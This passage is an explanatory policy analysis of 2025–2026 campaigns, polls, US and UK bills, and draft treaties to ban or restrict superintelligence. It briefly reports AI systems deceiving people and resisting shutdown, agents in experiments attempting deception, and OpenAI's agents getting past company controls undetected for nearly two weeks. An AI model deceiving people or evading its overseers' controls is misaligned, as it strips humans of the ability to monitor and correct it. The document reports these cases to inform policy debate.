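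Much of the disagreement is about the size of the danger. Ball put the chance that AI systems take control and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies could launch a superintelligence without regulation. These are not quite the same outcome, but that explains very little of the gap. The risk that a powerful new regulator would be abused is well worth taking if Tegmark is anywhere near right, but hardly worth it if Ball is.

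### What the polls measured

The institute published a poll alongside the statement as evidence that public buy-in was lacking. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, and that supporters promise "enormous benefits" while critics warn of "extreme risks".

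According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Since 30% chose "never", about 34% chose the conditional option, which is closer to what the statement proposes.

Only 5% wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". The institute counts them as the supporters of the status quo, and Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Both claims go further than the result supports. Bryson Gillette found that 16% accepted development either at full speed or through normal business processes, and the second option describes the status quo at least as well as the first. Tegmark's 95% also includes people with mixed views or none.

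Other answers in the same poll show that people hold such opinions loosely. Respondents could support more than one policy, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, while 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. Of the people who did well on a quiz about current AI, 72% opposed superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who did badly. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown, so a high score partly reflects awareness of the dangers.

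The alternative offered matters even more. A separate organisation polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The margin of error was 4.2 points.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | How should superhuman AI development proceed, if at all? | 30% never, about 34% only once proven safe, 5% as quickly as possible |
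| AI Policy Institute | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety and security standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |

Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% once voters could choose mandatory standards instead. The AI Policy Institute infers that people who choose a ban are mostly rejecting the absence of rules. That is plausible, but this ban covered every system more powerful than those of June 2026, so it was much wider than the one in the statement. The poll did not ask voters to choose between standards and a ban on superintelligence alone. The standards also had to keep AI from evading human control. If no company could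 meet that requirement for a superintelligence, the standards would prohibit it in practice, much as Tegmark's regulator would. The 82% figure has a different weakness, since respondents only had to agree with a cautious sentence, not weigh it against an alternative.

Opinion is more divided on general questions about AI. The Future of Life Institute cites an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll in which 44% expected AI to do more harm than good and 38% the opposite. In a 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. It suggested that its somewhat more neutral framing might explain why support was slightly lower than in another poll. The 2025 and 2026 results are better evidence that Americans want developers to prove they can control superintelligence first than that they want a ban. Still, none of them shows anything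 close to the strong public buy-in that the statement would require for building it.

### The campaigns of 2026

The next declaration covered much more than superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), datelined New Orleans, 26–28 January, opposes a "race to replace" people as creators, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs. The version published in March lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. Bengio, Bannon and Rice signed again, and so did Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In the accompanying *New Poll* (2026), more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters supported human oversight of AI. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements that the institute had selected, so the result depends partly on how appealing it made the alternatives.

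ControlAI concentrated on legislators. By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which relies partly on the group's own data. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, well under a tenth of the members of the two Houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians ControlAI met who did not already support the cause signed after the meeting. That is a high rate, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than their colleagues.

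Signatories of ControlAI's British *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. They ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but not explicitly for a ban. Signatories of the Canadian version, summarised in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, wrote in Persuasion that more than 150 lawmakers in the two countries wanted binding limits, "up to a ban". That wording is accurate, but not all of these lawmakers signed a call for prohibition.

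In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti says the group's work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where he and Tegmark testified. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading the British campaign for that recognition. ControlAI had also drafted a complete bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office.

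## What would the bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament forbid?

Both bills would make building a superintelligence a serious crime. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House of Representatives.

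Both bills combine a description of superintelligence with restrictions on earlier steps towards it. A criminal law has to tell people in advance what they may not do, which is hard when the forbidden thing doesn't exist yet. Legislators can describe superintelligence by its abilities, but a court can test whether a system fits that description only after somebody has built it, which supporters of a ban think would be too late. Legislators can also forbid steps towards it, such as very large training runs or teaching AI to hack. Those steps are easier to observe, but developers of ordinary products take many of them too, so the bills' restrictions would affect far more people than a ban on superintelligence alone.

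### The American definition

Sanders and Casar announced their plan on 3 September, before the bill was ready. Their summary from that day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two definitions of superintelligence, either of which was enough for a system to qualify. The first covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covered AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

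The first definition might have banned products already on sale. Matching human performance is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than of superintelligence, and a broad range of tasks could be fewer than half of all tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the company's president thought it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

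The sponsors narrowed this definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders's press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance and capabilities "across most domains". AI that only equals people no longer qualifies, and "most" is stricter than "a broad range". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the wording as most domains "or tasks". The addition could matter because programming and mathematics contain so many separate tasks that a model could beat people at most tasks while being good at only a few subjects.

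Even the narrower version sets a much lower bar than outperforming all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Neither the release nor Stan's account specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best expert in each field. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, uses criteria besides intelligence. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would set up a programme to assess AI that works for long stretches without supervision, is at least as good as people at most kinds of thinking, and might rewrite itself to escape human control. A highly intelligent system that only answered questions would not fit this description, but it could be a superintelligence under the Sanders and Casar bill.

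The second definition is closer to what supporters of a ban fear. The release widens it to include destroying humanity as well as disempowering it. But a developer who wants to obey the law cannot safely find out whether a new system could overthrow the government.

### The pause and the new department

The bill's temporary pause would have a much more immediate effect than its permanent ban. Stan reports that work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would have to stop at once. This limit is higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, so DeepSeek-R1 would fall below it. But any new flagship model would almost certainly exceed it.

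The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. That gives politicians a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. Congress could prolong it by underfunding the department, and a president could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules.

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Max Tegmark proposed a similar regulator in his debate with Dean Ball, but the department would get involved earlier, before a system is trained. The department would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such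 as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

Casar also pointed to a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. Whether the bill bans these characteristics or only has the department monitor them matters because current models already try to deceive, as a few agents did in experiments by Chen and colleagues. An outright ban on AI that can deceive would cover many chatbots, including some well below the 10²⁵ limit.

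Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, unlike the conditional one in the Future of Life Institute's statement. Yoshua Bengio and others who hope for safe superintelligence one day would need Congress to change the law.

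The new department would also have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, and the release mentions export controls and coordination with allies. The domestic ban would not depend on a treaty. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory US pause without a treaty.

### The British definition

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state. It covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the authorities (the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police). This text is a draft from May 2026, and details may have changed in the four months before Sobel introduced the bill.

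This definition doesn't mention human intelligence or computing power, so a court would not have to decide what counts as a cognitive task. But it is far from the ordinary meaning of superintelligence. The system Ball imagines, with genius-level ability in mathematics, coding and law, would qualify only if it could also threaten the authorities. A specialised hacking program that could shut down police and military communications might qualify even if it could do nothing else.

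The scope of the prohibition depends heavily on how single words are interpreted. Ordinary criminals often circumvent the police, so in practice the limit would depend on what a court regarded as serious damage to national security. It is also unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one.

### The British rules on precursors

The draft also restricts what it calls precursors of superintelligence, so most people who broke this law would probably do so without building anything that meets its definition. One precursor is computing power. The Home Secretary could designate major suppliers, who would have to record who uses their computing power, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report suspected offences. Unlike the American bill, the draft sets no limit on the size of a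 training run.

Four precursor skills get much stricter treatment:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into serious harm
- acquiring money or other financial resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as weapons

A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it with little or no meaningful human direction. Anyone who tries to materially improve one of these skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence, even if superintelligence was never their aim. Suppose a British company trains an agent to run an online shop by itself and pay for its own advertising and servers. If experts thought the training had meaningfully increased the agent's ability to acquire money, the company could have committed the same offence as somebody deliberately building a superintelligence. Intending the work to be beneficial would not be a defence.

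The draft also covers recklessness. If training materially improves one of the skills, the court presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping somebody else to do so. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person in the same position would not have. Breaking the Home Secretary's rules on precautions would normally prove this. Those rules would require developers to filter training data and avoid rewarding the forbidden skills. When weighing any further precautions, the court must ignore those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent one, so a company could not defend itself by pointing to its alignment work.

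These provisions go further than ControlAI's public case suggests. Andrea Miotti says other AI development should continue, including for defence. But a security firm that trains an agent to find weaknesses in its clients' networks also improves the agent's ability to break into networks without permission, and the draft has no exception for defensive use. The draft also binds the Crown, so the state has no general exception.

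### The offence of automating AI research

The draft calls automated AI research a "precursor accelerant" and would make it a separate crime, with the same penalties as building superintelligence. The offence covers AI systems that substantially carry out AI research and development, such as choosing hypotheses, designing training methods or running experiments. It also covers designing specialised AI chips. The draft would therefore restrict recursive self-improvement long before it produced a superintelligence.

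It would also restrict automated alignment research, the most serious alternative to a long halt. If researchers in Britain repeated the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents looked for ways to make other models behave better, they would apparently commit an offence that carries a life sentence. ControlAI could reply, as MIRI does, that nobody should trust AI with this work. But someone who thinks this research is the best hope of making superintelligence safe has a strong reason to oppose the clause, even if they support a ban on superintelligence.

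However, the offence applies only if the AI determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could therefore avoid the offence by having an employee sign off each stage and letting the AI do almost everything else. For the precursor skills, ControlAI ruled out human involvement that is merely "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on automated research has no such wording.

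The American bill may have a similar gap. Casar said it targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. If the law used that definition, it would not cover the self-improvement that Dario Amodei says has already begun, in which people are still in charge.

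### British penalties and enforcement

Under ControlAI's draft, individuals who develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If it carried on, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The court would also confiscate the model's weights, training data, code and hardware, and normally order their destruction.

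Under the draft, anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to a company's offence is also guilty of it, whether or not they are an executive. They have a defence if they can show that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft also protects whistleblowers and includes a scheme for people who report accidental breaches.

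Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without the company watching. If a system's skills were approaching a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order its developer to stop for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no law. The Home Secretary could also renew the order.

The restrictions in ControlAI's bill would apply only to work done or directed in Britain, so a company that trained a superintelligence entirely in California would commit no offence. The bill would therefore also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, and to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year.

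The May draft also contains mistakes that a court would struggle with. For example, the penalty for ignoring the rules on precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which requires the Home Secretary to review the evidence. This reference is easy to fix, but the broad wording of the offences is a harder problem.

### What the definitions would catch

No court has interpreted any of these provisions. The table applies them to GPT-6 Astra and to a specialised program that predicts protein shapes.

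| Provision | GPT-6 Astra | Protein program |
|---|---|---|
| US definition, summary of 3 September | Probably caught | Spared |
| US definition as introduced | Unclear | Spared |
| US pause from 10²⁵ operations | Successors caught; Astra itself unclear | Spared if trained with less |
| US precursor characteristics | Caught if these are banned outright | Unclear |
| UK definition of superintelligence | Unclear | Spared |
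| UK precursor skills | Training a better hacker caught | Spared while a scientist directs it |
| UK offence of automating AI research | Caught if it works without prior human approval | Spared |

Whether Astra exceeds human performance across most domains depends mainly on which humans the law sets as the standard. It probably outperforms an average adult, at least at work on a computer, but might well not outperform the best specialist in every field. There is no good public evidence that it could disempower humanity. The pause would stop OpenAI from training a larger successor, but Stan describes a pause on work, which would not obviously force the company to withdraw a finished model.

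The British definition is no easier to apply. In the summer, OpenAI's agents got past the controls of both OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, stresses that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. This shows that such systems can evade a well-resourced company for a while, but not that they could evade an army or an intelligence service.

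Neither definition of superintelligence would cover the protein program, because it does only one thing and threatens nobody by itself. The American list of precursor characteristics might cover it, though, because a program that helps design medicines might also help somebody design a biological weapon. The law would need to distinguish between these uses. The British draft handles this better, since its test is whether the AI could develop such a weapon independently. The developer of another narrow tool, one that designs AI chips without a person approving each main stage, could face life imprisonment.

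It is unclear whether a current frontier model would count as superintelligence under the two definitions, but the rules on earlier steps would clearly restrict the next frontier model. Someone deciding whether to support either bill should probably pay more attention to those rules than to the ban in its title.

### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders had already proposed a cruder bill in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack.

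The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products and sharing the economic gains with workers. New data centres would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the climate, win local consent, and create union jobs. Congress would then have to end the moratorium explicitly. American companies could not export chips or computers for large-scale AI to other countries until those countries passed comparable laws.

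The bill's findings quote the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but most of these conditions have nothing to do with superintelligence. The bill treats a data centre that trains frontier models the same as one that runs a hospital's software. It also wouldn't stop a company from training a much more capable model on the chips it already had. But it would be much easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because building sites are hard to hide and inspectors can recognise them without understanding AI. The version that Sanders introduced on 25 March, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), went to the Senate's commerce committee.

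### Prospects in December 2026

The British government has refused to back a ban, and a bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without government support. Some of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster might not vote for Sobel's bill, because the statement they signed does not explicitly call for a ban.

Neither version of the American bill has got beyond committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it in September as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome on the current path was an "existential catastrophe".

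Sanders and Casar wanted the bill to become a top priority if Democrats won back both houses in the November elections. Those elections ended full Republican control of Congress. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, since unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. A new majority could give it hearings, but Democrats would still have to agree on a measure from the party's left.

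Besides doubting that a ban is feasible, opponents object that it would sacrifice the benefits of AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would give up medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). Casar replied to this sort of worry by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs too. Smaller scientific tools could indeed mostly continue. But the pause would apply to the most capable general models, which also help with science, so the objection has some force even for people who don't want superintelligence.

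The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a "more measured approach". The White House argues that a pause would let rivals catch up. Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's new task force on AI, said in October that slowing down would not stop adversaries from advancing, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But he wanted companies to test their products and the government to be able to check their claims. In September the administration had chosen a voluntary accord, which six companies signed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of commitments to controls and audits.

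Trump has also made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government* reports that his science adviser must also write a federal definition of the new term. The order does not change statutes, so it would not affect what the Sanders and Casar bill forbids. But officials could soon use the same word for a customer-service chatbot and for a system that would have to be destroyed under the bill.

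Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He can veto the US bill while he is president, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. The bill therefore has almost no chance of becoming law before January 2029 unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote to override him.

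## How would an international treaty against superintelligence work?

The American and British bills would both require a government to seek an international ban, but they leave its contents to diplomats. Scher and colleagues have drafted a full agreement, with commentary on each article and precedents taken largely from arms control. It would forbid members from developing superintelligence or doing anything that materially advances towards it. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

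An inspector would find this definition as hard to apply as a court would find those in the two bills. The draft mostly avoids the problem by saying that if a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, the other members may presume it is trying to build superintelligence. A company that trained an oversized translation program would be in the same legal position as one that openly wanted to build superintelligence.

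### Who would be in charge

An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would set policy and appoint a director-general to run a technical body, which would track chips, supervise training and decide what research is allowed. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. If waiting posed a security risk, the director-general could act alone to change the technical limits for up to thirty days. Other countries could join the agreement, but they would have no vote on the council unless its members let them in. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

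*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much of the same wording but spreads power more widely. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten. Most decisions would need only a majority, so neither the United States nor China could block them alone.

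The two vetoes might persuade the United States and China to sign, but they would also make the agreement harder to enforce against either country. A member that suspected another of hiding a data centre could request a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues consider these inspections critical, but each one needs the council's consensus, so either country could apparently veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies to monitor the other. Under the book's text, by contrast, a majority of the council could order the inspection.

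### What a laboratory could still train and run

Suppose Canada has joined the agreement, and a laboratory there owns 1,000 H100 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices. The laboratory sells access to a general model that it trained earlier with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and also develops software that reads medical scans. With all its chips running at a realistic speed, it could train another model with 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

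Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the country has declared to the technical body. Canada would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. The laboratory would still own its chips and could probably leave them where they are, but the owner of a much smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and permission. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors would continuously check what the chips were doing, and the laboratory would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check.

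| What the laboratory wants to do | Would the agreement allow it? |
|---|---|
| Train a model with less than 10²² FLOP | Yes, without permission |
| Train a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval, and only with techniques on an official list |
| Train a new general model above 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Train a medical model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Only under a special exemption |
| Train its old general model further | Up to 10²³ FLOP, with approval above 10²² |
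| Keep selling access to the old model | Yes, on monitored chips |
| Publish a better method for reading scans | Yes |
| Publish a far cheaper way to train general models | No |

To get approval, the laboratory would have to submit all its training code, estimate the FLOP and let officials examine the data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present at the facility and agree in writing before training could start. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It would also pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so a Canadian company would have to reveal its methods to the home governments of its main competitors. Such companies would fare better under the book's text, whose agency would keep the details confidential unless it found a violation. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the company could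 go ahead, though the agency could extend this deadline as often as it liked.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 chips because a cluster of that size takes about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists could experiment freely, but a forbidden training run on unregistered chips would usually be too slow to be practical. They admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that the limit of 16 will be hard to enforce.

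The rule for older models looks weaker. People have already downloaded many of them, so the draft limits further training to 10²³ FLOP to prevent anyone from improving them much. But by the same arithmetic, someone with $500,000 of unregistered hardware (16 H100s) could pass that limit in about ten weeks, and they would be starting from a model much more capable than any they could build themselves.

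Letting companies keep using their existing models also made more sense in 2025 than it does now. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating a superintelligence, so inspectors mainly had to distinguish training a model from running one. Existing models may now be able to contribute more, if Anthropic is roughly right that Claude leads a quarter of its research. The Canadian laboratory could not lawfully use its old model for forbidden research, but an inspector could catch a violation only by knowing what the model was being used for. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably need to withdraw some existing models or monitor how people use them.

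### Which research would become illegal

Because better methods would gradually weaken the limit on FLOP, Scher and colleagues would also restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training a model across many small sites, or of evading the limits on FLOP
- designs for better AI chips
- advances in manufacturing them

The technical body would decide which of this research to allow under supervision and which to prohibit. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and they would have to stop everyone else from doing it. Each country would set its own penalties. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

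Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of many of them. It would be much harder to notice a few people trying a completely different approach to AI on ordinary computers. Many researchers would lose their jobs, and Scher and colleagues suggest paying them to do something else. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, which was set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

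They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. The closest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. Nobody knows whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violated freedom of speech. Scientists have also restricted their own research, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

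AI research is harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts. The draft would encourage research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, first appeared in a paper about machine translation. A regulator in 2017 might well have approved it as a better translation program.

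The restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft are narrower than those in the book's text, which cover anything that improves frontier training methods to make AI more capable or more efficient, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The book's agency could monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs, whereas Scher and colleagues mention only jobs. But their draft forbids methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed, and officials would have a lot of freedom to interpret those words.

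### Countries that refuse to join

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the agreement. Sales of other advanced chips, including those in smartphones, would need permission. Members could usually buy AI chips from one another, but the council would have to agree to every sale of chipmaking machines, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. This would lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a superintelligence after abandoning the agreement.

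Access to chips would be a strong reason to join. Countries that stayed out could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, but members could withdraw this access. The draft also says that only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Treaties ordinarily bind only the countries that accept them, so this rule would be more a threat to non-members than a legal obligation.

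Scher and colleagues use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, but their agreement would have to achieve much more. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, though India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and then left. Four exceptions in more than fifty years is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but MIRI believes that even one exception would be fatal in the case of superintelligence.

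### From complaints to military force

A country that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

The final step is what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Except in emergencies, countries would have to try other measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But any member could use force without the council's approval if it had credible evidence that somebody was developing superintelligence or about to start. The target could be a member or an outsider.

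The draft requires any use of force to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must spare civilians where practical, publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

The obvious objection is that this could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that countries already attack programmes they consider dangerous, regardless of any treaty. Their examples include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Scher and colleagues believe an explicit warning would deter violations and written rules would help prevent abuse.

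These examples show that countries are willing to carry out such attacks, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be far more dangerous, and a promise not to retaliate might no longer be reliable by then. The legal argument is also weak, because Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and training a model is not an armed attack. The council's review might not restrain the two strongest members either, since each could probably veto a finding against itself.

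False alarms would be a serious danger. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits wants to build superintelligence, so a country could use it to justify attacking a much less dangerous project. The requirement of proportionality should prevent this, but the attacker would be the first to judge what is proportionate. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, stopping one could be worth risking a war, but stopping a large translation program would not be. A government might have only days to find out which it was dealing with.

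### A treaty without force

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is a shorter and milder text. It has the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, with national regulation starting at 10²¹, but leaves the design of an international agency to later negotiations. Members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council and settle disputes peacefully. They would also set up a hotline between leaders and regularly rehearse how to stop a dangerous training run.

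Miotti's text goes much further in one respect, though. It requires countries to ban anyone from possessing or using a system above the limit, even one trained before the treaty. According to Scher and colleagues, there were between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. The Canadian laboratory would have to stop selling access to its old model. The ban would reduce the problem of existing models doing AI research, but Scher and colleagues think it is impossible to stop people from using models that anyone has been able to download.

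| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Supervised training | From 10²¹, under national rules | From 10²², with silence for 30 days counting as approval | From 10²², with written American and Chinese approval |
| Older models above the limit | Illegal to possess or use | Legal to run | Legal to run |
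| Governing body | Agency to be negotiated | Agency with a 15-member council | Council of the United States and China |
| Research | No ban; members lower the FLOP limit as methods improve | Broad restrictions | Narrower restrictions |
| Last resort | Report to the UN Security Council | Military force | Military force |

Governments might find Miotti's version easier to sign because it leaves out the most controversial powers. But a country that ignored it would face no penalty under the treaty itself, and any permanent member of the Security Council could veto action against its own AI projects.

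### Surveillance and authoritarian abuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would have substantial drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose sensitive information. Governments could also abuse their new powers. They would have a register of large chip clusters, control over some scientific publications and a reason to keep watching researchers. The draft also suggests a way for the council to turn off chips remotely if it cannot verify that their owner is complying.

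Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more likely than a treaty to lead to authoritarian rule. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology, and it might never be possible to remove them. They also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear plants, restricts exports and conducts extensive surveillance. They propose to limit abuse through transparency, narrowly defined powers and control by several countries.

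The comparison with a company is less helpful than it looks because it assumes that somebody can build a superintelligence that obeys them. The main reason for the agreement is that nobody knows how to do that. If MIRI is right about alignment, the alternative to the agreement is extinction rather than dictatorship, and most people would accept a lot of surveillance to avoid extinction. If MIRI is wrong, a small group could seize power, but governments could also deal with that danger in other ways, such as by requiring public control of the most powerful systems.

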